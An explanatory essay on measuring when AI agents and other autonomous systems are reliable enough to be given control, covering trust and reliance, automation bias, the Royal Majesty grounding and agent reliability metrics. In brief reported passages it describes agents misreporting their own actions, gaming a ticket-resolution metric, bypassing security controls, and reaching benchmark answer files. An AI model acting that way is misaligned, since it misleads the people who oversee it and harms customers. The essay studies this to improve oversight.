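# Measuring whether an autonomous system is reliable enough to be given control

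## What does it mean to delegate control, and what should an indicator show?

Delegating control to an autonomous system means giving it authority to decide or act within a stated scope, while a person or organisation stays responsible for what happens. *Autonomy and metrics of autonomy* (Antsaklis, 2020) dates the first aircraft autopilot to 1912, and ships, factories and chemical plants have run under partly automatic control for decades. Since the 1970s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tried to measure when such arrangements go well. The newest systems to receive this authority are AI agents, which use large language models to plan a task, operate other software and carry the task through many steps. Someone has to judge whether each system is reliable enough for its job, usually without being able to check every decision it will make. That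 person can use indicators, which are measured quantities that serve as evidence that the system, or a person working with it, will perform well enough.

A hypothetical firm receives 1,000 refund requests a day. A software agent decides 90% of them correctly, and a clerk working alone decides 95% correctly. If the agent decided every request, 100 customers a day would get the wrong answer, compared with 50 if the clerk could decide them all. The firm wants to know whether to let the agent decide some or all of the requests, with the clerk as operator (the person who supervises the system).

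### Automation, autonomy and delegation

Automation is the broadest term used here. The textbook chapter *Automation* quotes the standard definition, which covers any device or system that does all or part of something a human operator did or could have done. For example, a line of code that rejects every refund request after the return deadline is automation.

Autonomy is narrower, and people disagree about where it begins. The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, distinguished autonomous systems from automated ones by their discretion. An automated system follows prescriptive rules with no deviation, while an autonomous system composes and selects its own course of action towards a goal. It can do this because somebody has delegated a decision to it within specific boundaries. The deadline rule is therefore automated. An agent is autonomous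 if it reads the complaint, looks at the photograph of the broken kettle, searches the order history and then chooses a refund, a replacement or a refusal.

Antsaklis, a control engineer, defines autonomy without referring to a system's inner workings. In his definition, a system is autonomous with respect to a set of goals, under a set of uncertainties, if it can reach those goals without outside intervention. It is more autonomous if it can handle more uncertainty and still reach the same goals, and less autonomous if it needs more help. He compares an airport train with a car in a city. The train runs on protected rails and has little to handle beyond the flow of passengers, whereas the car meets traffic lights, pedestrians, bad weather and other drivers who change lanes without warning. He defines the level of autonomy as the measure of the set of goals multiplied by the measure of the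 set of uncertainties. This formula is more useful for comparing systems than for calculating a level, since somebody would first have to put numbers on both sets.

The airport train probably counts as slightly autonomous for Antsaklis and as merely automated for the Board, but this dispute matters less than what each definition contributes to measurement. Under Antsaklis's definition, a claim of autonomy is incomplete until it names the goals and the conditions. "The agent handles refunds" is too vague to test until it is narrowed to something like "the agent handles refunds on domestic orders in an ordinary week." The Board's definition explains why testing is necessary. A person can read a fixed rule and work out beforehand what it will do in every case, but this is impossible for a system with discretion, so the evidence has to come from watching how the system behaves.

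Delegating also differs from using a tool. A clerk who asks a language model whether a complaint looks genuine, and then decides, has used a tool. A clerk who lets the model decide and pay has delegated. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, describe this as a move from "answering" to "acting", and they point out that more changes hands than the task. People instruct agents in ordinary, under-specified language, so the agent also gets to interpret the request, choose the steps and decide how to report on them. That last part is awkward for anyone trying to measure the agent, because some of the evidence about its work comes from the agent itself. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts about agents from the forum site Reddit and found 6,623 accounts of failure in them. In about a tenth of those accounts, an agent had misreported its own actions, for example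 by reporting an update to a file that it had never made. (People choose what to complain about on Reddit, so this is a share of complaints, not a rate at which agents fail.)

A delegation also needs clear boundaries. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe delegation as transferring authority, responsibility and accountability within such boundaries, not just dividing labour. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes recording the boundaries in a digital credential that ties an agent to a responsible human, a set of permissions and a period of validity. The human can revoke the credential early. The refund agent's credential might name a manager, permit refunds but no changes to customers' bank details, and expire at the end of the quarter. An agent that exceeds its permissions has failed even if it gets the right result. Mittal and colleagues cite evidence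 that users often regret delegating when an agent oversteps what they authorised, even when they rate the final output a success.

How much reliability is enough depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task. Three matter most here: criticality (how bad failure would be), verifiability (how hard and costly it is to check the outcome) and reversibility (how far anyone can undo the effects). Sending an email, for example, is harder to undo than drafting one. The same 90% could be acceptable in an agent that drafts refund decisions for the clerk to sign, but poor in an agent that pays out money.

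The human half of the arrangement has its own name, supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Sheridan, in *Automation*, breaks it into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. For the clerk this would mean working out which requests the agent should handle, writing its instructions, watching what it does, finding out why it has begun to refuse valid claims, stepping in, and changing the instructions afterwards. None of that is deciding refunds. The clerk's 95% is a measure of the old job, and it is weak evidence of how well the same clerk would do the new one. (There are also many arrangements in between full human and full machine control, which researchers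 rank as levels of automation.)

### Trust, reliance and the performance of the pair

Once a machine does the work and a person supervises it, there are four separate things to measure:

1. What the system does. The agent decides 90% of requests correctly.
2. What the operator believes about the system, which is trust. The clerk might rate the agent as very dependable.
3. What the operator does, which is reliance. The clerk might let 98 decisions in 100 stand, or might open every file and start again.
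4. How the pair performs, meaning the share of customers who get the right answer once agent and clerk have both finished.

The second and third are the easiest to confuse, partly because researchers have used "trust" for both. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the operator's attitude that the system will help achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, which trust influences but does not determine. Beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect what they do.

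If the firm's logs show that the clerk accepts nearly everything, the clerk may think highly of the agent or may be behind with the queue. Better information about the agent's errors might help a clerk who thinks highly of it, but it wouldn't help one who is behind and needs fewer files.

The fourth quantity also does not follow from the first. The pair scores 90% if the clerk lets every decision stand, and 95% if the clerk ignores the agent and decides each request afresh, which is no better than the clerk alone. The pair scores above 95% only if the clerk corrects more than 50 of the agent's 100 daily errors, after subtracting any correct decisions that the clerk changes to wrong ones.

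In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named two ways operators can get reliance wrong. Misuse is relying on a system when one should not, and disuse is rejecting a system when one should rely on it. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a faulty automated navigation system in charge and drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not intervene as it crashed the aircraft. In an example of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

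Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and they trace many of them to designers who forget how rare the alarming condition is. Suppose one machine in 1,000 has a fault, and a detector always catches it but also goes off for 1% of healthy machines. Out of 1,000 machines, the detector flags about eleven, and about ten of those are healthy. An operator who learns to ignore the detector is responding sensibly to experience, but will also ignore the alarm for the real fault.

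They also use the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a function without regard for the people who will have to work with it. Abuse can cause both of the other failures. A firm that gives one clerk 1,000 decisions a day and a button marked "approve all" is largely responsible for the misuse that follows.

Identifying misuse or disuse requires knowing what the system was capable of in the cases at hand, as well as what the operator did. An operator who accepts 98 decisions in 100 is misusing the system if many of the accepted ones were wrong, but showing good judgement if the two rejected ones were the only errors. Trust calibration concerns whether the operator's trust matches the system's capability.

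### What "90% correct" leaves open

The refund agent's 90% is a true statement about the first quantity, and it is still not enough to decide on.

For one thing, the average accuracy doesn't show which requests fail. Suppose the agent's errors are spread evenly and unpredictably across all requests. If the firm sends any 100 requests to the clerk and leaves 900 to the agent, it can expect 95 correct decisions from the clerk and 810 from the agent, or 905 in all. The clerk alone would get 950 right, given enough time to handle them all. But if every error falls on one recognisable kind of request, such as subscriptions cancelled partway through, and there are 100 of these a day, the firm can send that kind to the clerk. If the clerk is as accurate on these as on the rest, the total is 95 plus 900, or 995, which is more than the clerk or the agent would get right alone. The agent scores 90%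 in both cases. Real errors presumably fall somewhere in between, and a firm that knows only the average cannot tell where.

The percentage also counts every error equally, so refusing a customer who is owed 8 dollars affects it as much as paying a fraudulent claim for 8,000 dollars.

Some errors are also less likely to be noticed than others. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses to pay will often complain, which lets the firm correct the mistake, but one whom it wrongly pays has good reason to keep quiet. Mittal and colleagues showed scenarios of agents failing to 73 experienced users, who rated each of 23 types of failure for severity and for how easy it would be to notice. Users tended to rate the more severe types as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing), which suggests that they expect this pattern to be general. The types rated both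 severe and hard to notice included agents bypassing security controls and agents taking consequential steps without asking. These ratings record what users expect, not how often they actually miss failures, and the causation could run the other way, since a failure may seem worse to people because they imagine not seeing it. Even so, a firm would be unwise to assume that the errors it hears about are representative of all the errors its agent makes.

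### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator has to be available before the decision it informs. This is difficult because the most convincing evidence of safety is a record of what happened, which arrives only after any harm. Work on automated vehicles separates lagging measures, which count actual outcomes such as crashes, from leading measures, which track behaviour that correlates with those outcomes. Hard braking would probably be a leading measure. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, written for British regulators, concludes that a single measure from traffic safety statistics is not sufficient and that regulators need both kinds. The decision to delegate control also recurs, so a test score from before launch is not enough. The Defense Science Board wanted people to be able to determine, after deployment, whether a system is still operating reliably and within its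 competence, so that they can act if it is not.

An indicator also has to predict performance in actual use. The refund agent's 90% may come from last year's requests, before a new product line arrived and before customers learned which phrases get a refund. Mittal and colleagues found that feedback from real users was a surprisingly poor guide to how agents fail in use. They asked participants to recall a time when an agent had let them down, and about half described a specific failure. How often participants recalled a type of failure was essentially uncorrelated (−0.06) with how many recognised it when they later read a scenario. For example, 13 of 16 people had met agents that flatter or apologise too much, but nobody had mentioned this when asked to recall a failure. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, so the ranking is rough, but the result suggests that monitoring an agent by waiting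 for complaints could miss common failures.

The measure should include how severe failures are as well as how many there are, and here too, asking people is not quite enough. One participant in the same study threw away everything an agent had changed and redid the fix by hand, but called the failure "slightly serious". For refunds, the firm can do better by recording money wrongly paid, money wrongly withheld and hours spent fixing the errors.

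Finally, an indicator should be hard to game. Occupational Health & Safety's *RAND Report Offers Framework for Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (2018) reports that the research institute RAND set four conditions for measures of vehicle safety: they must be valid, feasible, reliable and "non-manipulatable". "Reliable" here describes the measure, not the vehicle. For example, California's disengagement rate tracks how often a test vehicle drops out of automated driving. In *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Gyagenda and Roth (2023) object that a company can lower this rate without improving the vehicle, by choosing easy routes, quiet hours or good weather. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target.

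An indicator can be gamed without anyone intending it. One Reddit user in Mittal and colleagues' collection described a support agent that the user's team had measured on how fast it resolved tickets. The agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were gone. If the firm judges the refund agent by customer complaints, the agent can get a perfect score even more easily, by approving every request. Someone outside the team that runs the agent could instead draw a random sample of its decisions and decide each case again from scratch. This would be slower and more expensive, but approving everything would not improve the agent's result.

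## Why is delegation hard to avoid and hard to supervise?

The refund firm could avoid most of these measurement problems by not delegating. The clerk could decide every request, or could check each of the agent's decisions before the firm paid out any money. For some tasks, one of these is the right choice. The argument that organisations will delegate anyway has four steps, some stronger than others.

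### Speed, volume, checking and competition

Some decisions come too fast for a person to make. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the example of a pressurised water nuclear reactor, which can fail within seconds and without warning. An operator may need several minutes to work out what is happening, so the response has to be automatic.

Refund requests can wait a few hours, but a firm may receive 1,000 a day. One clerk working eight hours without breaks would have about 29 seconds for each. If a careful decision takes five minutes, the firm needs eleven clerks. The volume argument for delegation is therefore mostly about money, since people could make these decisions but the firm may not want to pay for enough clerks.

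Letting the agent decide and having the clerk check is a compromise that often saves little work. To check whether the agent was right to refuse a claim, the clerk has to read the complaint, look at the photograph and search the order history, which is most of the work of deciding. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer aid than without it, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

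AI agents give a supervisor even more to check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce intermediate steps and results faster than their users can meaningfully review them. The firm also can't do all its checking before launch, because the agent chooses its own steps. A few lines of code can handle some checks, such as confirming that no refund exceeds the price the customer paid, but they can't determine whether the kettle arrived broken.

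The last step is competition. A firm with eleven clerks is slower and has higher costs than a rival that lets an agent decide and answers customers in seconds with one clerk. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers largely judge agents by speed, accuracy and throughput, and such firms would compete on the same measures. This step has the least evidence behind it. It depends on the rival's errors costing less than the salaries it saves, and a rival that pays thousands of dollars a day to fraudsters may not keep its advantage for long.

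### The case for keeping authority with people

Delegation can still be avoided. For processes that can fail within seconds, Bainbridge advises against building them if nobody can make the automatic response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, apply similar reasoning to software. They reviewed agent products and research to assess how more autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They found that it brings both benefits and risks for some values, including efficiency, but concluded that the risks to privacy, safety and security grow as people cede control. They object to agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. With less autonomous agents, developers still decide which functions an agent can use and can block dangerous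 ones.

Their historical example is a false alarm from around 1980, when warning computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people discovered the error by comparing one warning system with another. A fully automatic response might not have made that comparison.

Some researchers want full autonomy because they think it would help explain human intelligence or compensate for human error and irrationality. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over a system with general human-level abilities. Their review lists what could go wrong as autonomy increases but doesn't measure how often it happens, so a firm could accept the list and still think the risks worth taking.

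A more practical reply is that their restriction would still allow most delegation. It would allow the refund agent, which chooses among functions that its developers wrote, and the agent would still get 100 decisions wrong each day. Keeping a person's authority to reject decisions helps only if that person notices which ones to reject.

Mitchell and colleagues (2026) are pessimistic about current practice, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who work through agents get less practice at the judgement that supervision requires. They also face a stream of approval requests and eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. The paper recommends that developers and employers design for supervision rather than give it up, for instance by having users record their own decision before they see the agent's, or by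 rotating people between assisted and unassisted work.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because users of a search engine judge a document it returns, while users of an agent have to authorise one action in a plan already under way. That is a good reason to expect supervision to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. The evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite on AI and skill loss is also early. It includes users' own accounts and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but neither measures how well people supervise.

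Better explanations and logs might also help, and Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. However, an explanation can be wrong or inspire too much trust, and no display prevents fatigue during a long session. A firm choosing an agent today can't assume that agents will become so dependable that nobody needs to supervise them. Some people expect better training to achieve this, which would remove most of the problem.

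### Bainbridge's ironies

The evidence that supervision weakens as automation improves is older and firmer. Bainbridge, writing about process plants and flight decks, observed that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including watching for faults and taking over when one appears.

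Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the plant swing around the target. An expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may perform like an inexperienced operator. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual despite being out of practice.

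Knowledge fades in the same way. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills. A clerk who has decided refunds for ten years knows what a suspicious claim looks like, but someone hired to watch the agent may never learn this.

Operators who only monitor a process also lose situation awareness, which is their grasp of what the process is currently doing. They then struggle to step in, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a machine has no time to do this.

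Watching for faults is also hard. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies, including Mackworth's from 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

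Even a perfectly alert operator would have difficulty supervising a computer that makes better decisions than a person. Firms often install a computer for that reason and then ask a person to judge whether its decisions are right, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The refund clerk does not have this problem yet because, given enough time to decide properly, the clerk is more accurate than the agent. That would change if the agent improved enough.

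The other problems would grow as well. The agent now makes 100 errors a day, and a clerk who opens files at random will come across an error in about one of every ten. If a later version made only one error a day, a clerk who read 100 files a day would come across an error about once in two working weeks, and would probably have stopped looking carefully by then. Customers would still be much better off, because 99 fewer errors a day would outweigh anything the clerk missed. Bainbridge's argument matters most where a single missed failure can do great damage.

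### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency, in this research, means checking an automated system too little because it seems to be working. Automation bias is the tendency to base a decision on a machine's advice without thoroughly examining the other information available. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) studied both in two experiments.

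For the first, they trained 56 engineering students to diagnose faults in a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. One group of 14 worked by hand throughout. The other three groups had an automated aid for the middle three of five 40-minute blocks. One group's aid only diagnosed each fault, another's also listed the actions to take, and the third's carried out the whole response once the student confirmed it. The researchers told the aided students that the aid was not perfect and to check its diagnoses. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

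Of the 42 aided students, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, but 13 of the 14 who worked by hand diagnosed the same fault correctly. The share who accepted the error ranged from 36% to 50% depending on the kind of aid, which was not a significant difference. Of the 18 who accepted it, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

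Students still did better on average with the aid. They diagnosed close to 100% of the routine faults correctly, compared with 91% for students working by hand. Over all 19 faults, that is roughly 18.6 correct diagnoses with the aid and 17.3 without it. Whether relying on the aid is worthwhile depends on how much harm the nineteenth fault could do.

There was also some sign of skill loss. When the aids stopped, the students who had used the most automated one were the only aided group that had not improved at stabilising the system by hand. The effect was weak, but the students had used the aid for only two hours.

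The second experiment tested whether seeing a failure makes people more careful. All 88 students used the most automated aid, and half of them saw it make a mistake at the start of the session. After a further 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave every student a wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had seen the earlier mistake accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not.

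The researchers stopped the simulation at that moment and asked the students what they had seen. Of the 11 who had accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not recall them correctly, and three of those four remembered a normal flow of nitrogen when the display had shown a much lower one. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. This is a problem for a firm that measures supervision by its logs, because a log can record that the clerk opened a file but not whether the clerk took in its contents.

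Manzey and colleagues expected students to become more careless after a longer run of correct diagnoses from the aid, but the length of the run had no significant effect. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 accepted its wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did after twenty. A session of a few hours may be too short to show how people at work are affected by years of using an aid that rarely fails.

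Professional operators have made mistakes similar to those of the engineering students in the simulator. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots used decision aids for dealing with ice forming on an aircraft in flight. The pilots made better decisions with an accurate aid than with no aid, but worse decisions with an inaccurate one, especially when it recommended a response as well as identifying where the ice was.

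### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously. In June 1995, the satellite navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed so quietly that nobody on the bridge noticed for more than 33 hours. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Lee and See put the drift at 24 hours, but the times in the board's report indicate a longer one.

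The ship left Bermuda for Boston around noon on 9 June with 1,509 people aboard. The NTSB found that the ship's GPS antenna cable came loose about 52 minutes later. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its course and speed. Nobody had programmed the autopilot to detect the change, so it stopped correcting for wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship west-southwest of its route.

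The officers plotted their position on a chart every hour, but they took it from the GPS. The map on the radar display agreed with the chart, apparently because it used the same faulty position. The bridge also had a receiver for Loran-C, a separate positioning system based on radio stations on land. The officers treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed, and the second officer testified that he did not use it to verify the GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems' positions at 17:00 and 18:00 on 10 June and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the GPS error, which reached 17 miles the same evening.

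At about 18:45, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected to find the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye, but he assumed it was the buoy. When the captain asked about the buoy, he said the ship had passed it and did not mention that he had seen it only on radar.

The second officer took over at 20:00. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, and he acknowledged the reports but did not act on them. When the captain visited the bridge, the displays showed the ship within 200 metres of its intended track, and nobody told him about the lights. According to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal*, the last warning was a lookout's report of blue and white water dead ahead, and the second officer again did nothing. The article adds that he had twice told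 the captain he had seen the next buoy when he had not.

At about 22:25 the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. The officers then plotted the ship's position from Loran-C, which showed that it was on the shoal. Nobody was hurt, and the NTSB put the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on the warnings. More vigilant officers would probably have caught the error, as would an autopilot that raised an alarm when it lost the satellite signal. The officers' checks failed largely because they weren't independent. The officers mostly compared the GPS with displays that depended on it, whereas the people who exposed the missile alarm as false had compared separate warning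 systems.

### When the only indicator is that nothing has failed

The watch officers described the first 24 hours of the voyage as uneventful, but the GPS had no signal for about 23 of those hours. Anyone who judged the navigation system by its lack of incidents would have thought it increasingly reliable as the ship moved further off course.

A supervisor who cannot inspect every decision has to rely on some summary of how the system is doing. By default, that summary is that nothing seems to have gone wrong, which could mean that the system is working well or that it is failing and nobody is looking. Suppose the refund firm's log shows that the clerk reversed no decisions in a month. The firm knows that the agent makes about 100 errors a day, so it can tell that the clerk is missing them. A firm without a separate estimate of the error rate could read the same log as evidence that the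 agent had stopped making errors.

Each day without a visible failure also gives the clerk a reason to check less, and a clerk who checks less will find fewer failures, so the record looks even cleaner. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a further risk, which they have not measured, if developers use approvals to train the agent. A tired supervisor may approve whatever reads smoothly, and training would then reward confident, easily skimmed summaries more than plans that invite questions. Even a carefully checked record must be very long before it provides much evidence about rare failures.

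The firm therefore needs at least one measure of the agent's errors that doesn't depend on the clerk noticing them, such as the random sample that someone outside the team decides again. It also needs to know whether the clerk is still catching errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and treating missed ones as a sign that the supervisor needs a break or more training. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often on purpose to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. The firm could partly answer her objection by telling the clerk about the practice and by planting errors only in the review queue, where a missed one cannot reach a customer.

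## How is the reliability of an autonomous system's behaviour measured?

The refund agent's success rate is the share of its decisions that prove correct when someone outside the refund team decides a random sample of its cases again. Most tests of AI agents report the same kind of figure. Researchers give the agent one attempt at each task in a fixed set, called a benchmark, and count how many it completes. The result is easy to understand, but it covers only part of reliability. Reliability is how dependably a system does what it should over repeated runs and changing conditions, and it includes how badly the system fails.

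Engineers define reliability more strictly, classically as the chance that a system will do its job for a stated length of time, in stated conditions, without failing (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). To calculate it, they have to define failure, describe the mix of demands the system will face and list its operating conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which gives this definition, argues that nobody can yet do this for AI agents in general. An agent may reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, people may ask it for almost anything, and the software around it keeps changing. The paper offers working measures to use in the meantime. A refund firm is better placed than most, because it can look through last month's requests and write down what counts as a wrong decision.

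### Two agents that are right 90% of the time

Suppose the firm is choosing between two agents. Agent A has a 90% chance of getting any request right on each attempt. Agent B always gets the same 90% of requests right and always gets the other 10% wrong. If each agent attempts every request once, both score about 90% and the firm can't tell them apart. It can if it runs every request five times, starting afresh each time.

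| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@5 (at least one success in five runs) | 0.99999 | 0.90 |
| pass^5 (five successes in five runs) | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over all tasks. It suits work where someone can pick out the successful attempt, such as writing a program that has to pass automatic tests. A customer gets only one decision, so pass@5 makes agent A look much better than it would be in use.

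Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. For agent A, the chance that five attempts all succeed is 0.9^5, or 0.59. On the other 41% of requests, agent A would give at least one wrong answer in five attempts. Agent B stays at 0.90 however often the firm repeats the test. Pass^k falls as k rises for any agent whose results vary between attempts, so the figure means little without the number of attempts.

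Even pass^k mixes how often an agent succeeds with how consistent its results are. To measure consistency separately, Rabanser and colleagues use outcome consistency, the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded on a task. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task therefore scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds in half its runs.

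The 0.64 in the table is agent A's true value. A test with five runs would give about 0.71 on average, because chance makes so few runs look more uniform than the agent is. An agent that tossed a coin on every request would score about 0.2 on the same test, although its true value is 0.

An early preprint of the study miscalculated this measure. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a dashboard of the results, the old formula gave zero to every task on which the runs didn't all agree. An agent that succeeded in four out of five runs got 0 for that task, whereas the corrected formula gives 0.36. Consistency figures quoted from the preprint are therefore too low.

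One reason to choose agent B is that the firm can send the requests B always gets wrong to the clerk, if it can recognise them. But agent A has an advantage that its consistency score doesn't reflect. If its errors are independent from one run to the next, the firm could run each request five times and take the majority decision, which would be right at least 99.1% of the time. Repetition wouldn't make agent B more accurate, because it gets the same requests wrong every time. Real agents probably fall somewhere between the two, and the firm can find out which remedy is worth trying by running the same requests several times.

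### Consistency, robustness and safety as numbers

Rabanser and colleagues found four recurring dimensions in how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge their systems. Consistency is whether the system behaves the same way under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can indicate when it is likely to fail, which they measure from its stated confidence. Safety is how often it breaks its rules and how much harm results. They divided these dimensions into twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1.

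The consistency metrics compare the agent's actions across runs as well as its results. One metric compares how often each type of action appears, and another compares the order of the actions. If the refund agent sometimes opens the order history before the photograph and sometimes after it, the first metric stays at 1 and the second drops. The metric for resources such as time and money divides the standard deviation of each resource's use by its mean, averages these ratios, and raises e to minus the average. If the only resource were money, an agent whose cost per request averaged 10 cents with a standard deviation of 5 cents would score e^−0.5, or 0.61.

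Robustness is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, with a maximum of 1. If customers' typos reduced the refund agent's success rate from 90% to 81%, it would score 0.90. An agent that fell from 20% to 18% would get the same score, so a high score doesn't mean the agent usually succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues calculate this ratio separately for faults in the agent's tools, changes in the format of its data and rewording of its instructions.

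The safety score is 1 minus the product of two numbers: the share of tasks on which the agent broke a rule, and the average severity of those violations. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If the agent breaks several rules on one task, only the worst violation counts.

The overall reliability score is a simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an agent could behave safely 99% of the time, cause catastrophic harm the other 1%, and barely lower its average. They recommend treating safety as a separate hard constraint.

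Their safety score is also an average, so it has some of the same weakness. An agent scores 0.99 whether it causes the worst kind of harm on 1% of tasks or commits a minor violation on 4%. The severity weights don't help much, because the worst violation counts only four times as much as a minor one, while the cost of a wrong refund can range from a few dollars to thousands. A firm that wants a safety limit would do better to count severe violations separately.

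### Results for 15 models

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, including refunds, and counts a task as a success only if the agent leaves the airline's database in the right state. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

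Every agent attempted every task five times. Where a model allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in its output, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They also had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite each instruction in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In other runs they renamed data fields and changed date formats, or gave each tool call a 20% chance of a simulated fault, such as a timeout.

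Before publishing the final version, the researchers found that agents could sometimes get GAIA's answers. Agents could open a file containing the answers, and some went straight to copies on the web. The researchers then blocked access to both the file and the copies.

Success rates rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

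Outcome consistency on the dashboard ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents were better at repeating the same kinds of action (0.77 to 0.90) than at repeating them in the same order (0.58 to 0.78). Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

Some of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, because an agent that nearly always fails is also consistent. The least accurate agent on the dashboard completes 16.7% of its tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80. The lowest score, 0.55, belongs to an agent that completes 50.3%. Applying the formula to an agent's average success rate gives the lowest outcome consistency it can have, which is about 0 for an agent at 50% but 0.64 for one at 90%. Rabanser and colleagues wanted measures that were independent of accuracy,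 but this one is not fully independent. It is most informative when comparing agents with similar success rates.

Most agents coped well with faults and reformatted data, usually with robustness scores above 0.9. They had more trouble with reworded instructions, where scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Rewording had little effect on most of the leading models on τ-bench, but a large effect on several of them on GAIA. An agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question may run an entirely different web search, whereas the airline booking system in τ-bench allows only a few actions.

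The fault test may have been too easy, which might explain why agents could handle technical failures but not a change of wording, a result Rabanser and colleagues found counterintuitive. In their published pseudocode, the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. If it ran as printed, agents had to deal with a failure in only about 2% of calls.

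The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. On τ-bench, however, the most common violation for all models was an incorrect charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but on their dashboard nine of the 15 agents have a harm score below 0.5, which means that their average violation was worse than "medium".

### Does reliability really lag behind capability?

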